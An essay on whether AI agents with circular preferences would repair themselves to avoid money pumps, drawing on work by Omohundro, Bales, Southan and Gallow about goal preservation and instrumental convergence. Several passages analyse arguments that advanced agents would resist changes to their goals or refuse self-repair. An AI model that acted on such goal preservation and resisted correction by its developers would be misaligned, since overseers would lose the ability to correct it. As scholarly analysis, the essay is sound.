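To recognise a money pump, an agent needs only to prefer more of some resource to less, and to compare what it had before a series of trades with what it has afterwards. An AI shopkeeper that keeps proper accounts could do this even if it had never considered whether its preferences satisfied four axioms. An agent would need much more to remove every violation of those axioms, including violations that don't show up in its accounts.

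Krueger thinks that random changes and evolutionary pressure may carry AI systems across boundaries that they wouldn't cross by improving themselves. If he is right, anticipating exploitation can't fully replace selection, because training or competition may first have to produce an agent that minds losing resources and can trace its losses to its own preferences.

### Three ways to deal with a circle

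Suppose an AI agent discovers that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can remove one of these preferences, or keep all three and hope that no trader exploits them. It can also keep all three and follow a rule about which trades to accept.

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences. Dropping one without reversing it isn't enough, because an agent that still prefers A to B and B to C, for example, must prefer A to C to satisfy transitivity. Each reversal produces a different ranking, and the circle gives no reason to choose one over another, so two identical agents could end up with different preferences. The agent could also become indifferent between all three options, which would be coherent but would mean giving up all three preferences to remove one circle.

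Bales explains why an agent might not want a repaired successor. The maker prefers C to A. If its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the maker considers a change for the worse. With the coffee drinker's prices, the maker would give up a unit to get C instead of A. A successor that gives up a unit to get A instead of C therefore leaves the maker at least 2 units worse off by its own reckoning, one for the payment and at least one for the worse cup.

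The objection assumes that the maker cares which option is chosen, whoever chooses it. If it cared only about its own cups, it wouldn't mind what its successor drank. It also wouldn't mind if a trader money-pumped its successor, unless the two shared a bank account, so it would have less reason to repair the successor. The maker can also reduce the problem by reversing whichever preference will matter least. For example, reversing the preference between A and C does no harm if nobody ever offers its successor that choice.

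A rule would avoid Bales's objection, but some rules still let the agent end up worse off than it started. Suppose the agent starts with A and 100 units and refuses only to go back to a cup it has given up. It swaps A for C, then C for B, and stops with 98 units. It has avoided completing the cycle, but it would still rather have A and 100 units. A better rule is never to accept a swap that leaves it with something worse than something it held earlier. The agent then accepts C but refuses B, because B with 98 units is worse than A with 100. It ends up with C and 99 units, which it prefers to what it had at the start. Under this rule it can never finish with something worse than it began with, whatever the trader offers. The rule requires resoluteness, since the agent has to refuse B even though it prefers B to the cup it has.

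Some invented numbers show when each option makes sense. Suppose that a trader who finds the agent will take all of its 100 units. Reversing a preference takes work worth 0.5 units a year, and the successor pays to swap C for A once a year, which the maker counts as a loss of 2 units. Following the rule requires records worth 0.2 units a year. The table gives the expected loss per year, by the maker's own reckoning:

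| Chance of meeting a trader in a year | Keep the circle | Reverse a preference | Follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 10%, with records worth 4 units | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |

When traders are very rare, the agent does best to leave its circular preferences alone. When they are more common, the rule is usually the best protection, and the agent stays incoherent. Reversing a preference is worthwhile only when traders are common and keeping records takes a lot of resources.

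Keeping records may well be hard for some AI agents. A language model that remembers nothing from earlier conversations could swap A for C in one conversation, C for B in the next, and B for A in a third, without breaking the rule in any of them. To avoid this, it would have to check a shared ledger before every trade, as would a thousand copies that spend from the same account. A reversed preference, by contrast, protects every copy in every conversation. Agents might find their own ways to keep records. Krueger and one of his readers both remembered a simulated robot that lacked a reliable memory and learned to store information in its surroundings or in the position of its arms, though neither could find the source.

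The ability to rewrite preferences also creates a weakness. Omohundro worried that an arsonist might persuade a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. An agent that changes its preferences whenever somebody points out an inconsistency is easy to mislead, because an adversary can invent an inconsistency and suggest a repair that serves its own ends. An agent that doesn't fully understand itself might also remove something it would later miss. Both risks give an agent reason to adopt a rule it can later drop rather than permanently change what it wants.

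### What people do about their own inconsistencies

Humans can foresee some of their own mistakes, so their behavior is a rough test of whether agents repair themselves in advance. Omohundro pointed out that people spent 8 billion dollars a year on self-improvement, which he called "in some sense a force of nature". Even if Americans spent all of it, that was less than 30 dollars each. Some self-improvement, such as a course on public speaking, also isn't meant to find or fix circular preferences.

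Researchers who assessed his argument as a forecast thought people were evidence against it. Few people work at becoming more rational, and some avoid it. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. Other people give up clear thinking for pleasure, or turn down demanding careers that would bring them money and influence.

Most of these examples are weak. Someone who values free time can turn down a career and still maximise expected utility. Rationality is also mainly useful as a means to other ends, so a person who gives up some of it for an enjoyable evening may be getting what she wants. And people can't edit their preferences directly, which makes repair much harder for them than it might be for software. Cotton's warning is more interesting, because he feared that a better thinker would come to want the wrong things. An AI agent might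 refuse to repair itself for the same reason.

Showing people an inconsistency and seeing whether they removed it would be better evidence. The statistician Leonard Savage made the usual pair of choices when he first saw Allais's example, then decided he had made a mistake and changed one of them. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave students written arguments for and against the independence axiom, few who had violated it changed their minds. People whom experimenters repeatedly put through money pumps did become more consistent. They seem to have learned more from losing money than the students did from reading arguments, though the two experiments concerned different inconsistencies.

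An AI agent might respond better to argument than people do, or might simulate the losses and learn from them. But the human evidence gives no reason to assume that an intelligent agent will remove a violation just because it knows about it.

### Do agents have reason to keep their goals?

An agent that repairs its preferences changes some of what it wants, and many writers on AI expect advanced agents to resist such changes. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument. An agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never take an action that it predicts will alter that function, because afterwards it would no longer maximise the original function. Adversaries can create exceptions, as with the machine that makes itself hate breaking promises.

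Omohundro used this argument to predict that machines will protect their goals once they are coherent. The argument is weaker for a machine that isn't yet coherent, because such a machine has no single utility function to protect. It can judge a repair only by its current preferences, which conflict. Reversing its preference for C over A would stop the pump, which is good if the machine judges by its preference for more money but bad if it judges by its preference for C over A.

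In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, even if the agent is coherent. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is having good reasons for one's ends. Predictions about AI usually assume only means-rationality. They argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because it never neglects a goal it still has.

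A critic tested this with a simplified version of one of Southan and colleagues' examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. The critic says that she was irrational not to press the button, since she still wanted a blue wall then and knew that she wouldn't get one. Southan and colleagues reply that someone who abandons a goal fails at it only after she no longer has it.

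The critic seems right about agents that want the wall to be blue whether or not they still care about it tomorrow. Another reader described the difference with two formulas for what an agent might maximise:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is what the agent values now, and $V_t$ is what it will value at time $t$. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can make 10 today in either of two ways, one of which will also make it want cakes instead from tomorrow on. If it keeps its goal, it will make 10 more paperclips tomorrow; otherwise it will make 10 cakes. The first formula gives a value of 20 for keeping the goal and 10 for changing it, while the second gives 20 for both. An agent that used the second formula would want to give itself very easy goals, and the reader thought it strange to expect such agents.

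Southan answered that his argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function and isn't a prediction. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that giving up a goal doesn't make an agent instrumentally irrational.

If that is correct, means-rationality allows a circular agent to repair itself, which weakens Bales's objection. But means-rationality doesn't require the repair. The coffee drinker could just as rationally stop caring about coffee, or about money. Predicting which change she will make would require knowing how she revises her goals, and means-rationality doesn't determine that.

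Agents may still have a general tendency to keep their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents would do if their basic desires were chosen at random, and he found a bias towards preserving those desires. An agent with circular preferences might share this bias. It would then tend to keep those preferences and look for some other protection, such as the rule about trades. But Gallow's method assumes agents that decision theory can describe, so his result doesn't settle what incoherent agents would do.

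*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the idea that an advanced agent would have a single overriding goal. It argues that having many values keeps an intelligence adaptable in an unpredictable world, and that a superintelligence wouldn't eliminate this variety. An agent with many values can still be coherent, since a utility function can give weight to chess, checkers and many other things. The argument is stronger against repairs that simplify an agent's values. An agent that removed its circular preferences by caring about fewer things would be harder for traders to exploit but might cope less well with everything else.

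### Self-modification in 2026

In 2026, no leading developer lets an AI system decide on its own what its successor should want. The closest thing to Omohundro's self-improving machine is an AI system that helps its developers build its successor.

Such a system can change a successor to some extent, which is one of the four things anticipation requires. But the developer decides what the changes are for. If the system found circular preferences in a model it was helping to train, it would normally report or correct them because it was instructed to, not because of its own preferences. Bales's objection then matters less, since a system that follows instructions can build a successor whose choices it wouldn't make itself.

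As AI systems do more of the design work, convenience may affect preferences as much as the risk of exploitation does. One of Krueger's readers suggested that an AI system that programs its successors will tend to give them goals that are easy to program, debug and reason about. A single scoring formula fits that description better than a thousand separate comparisons.
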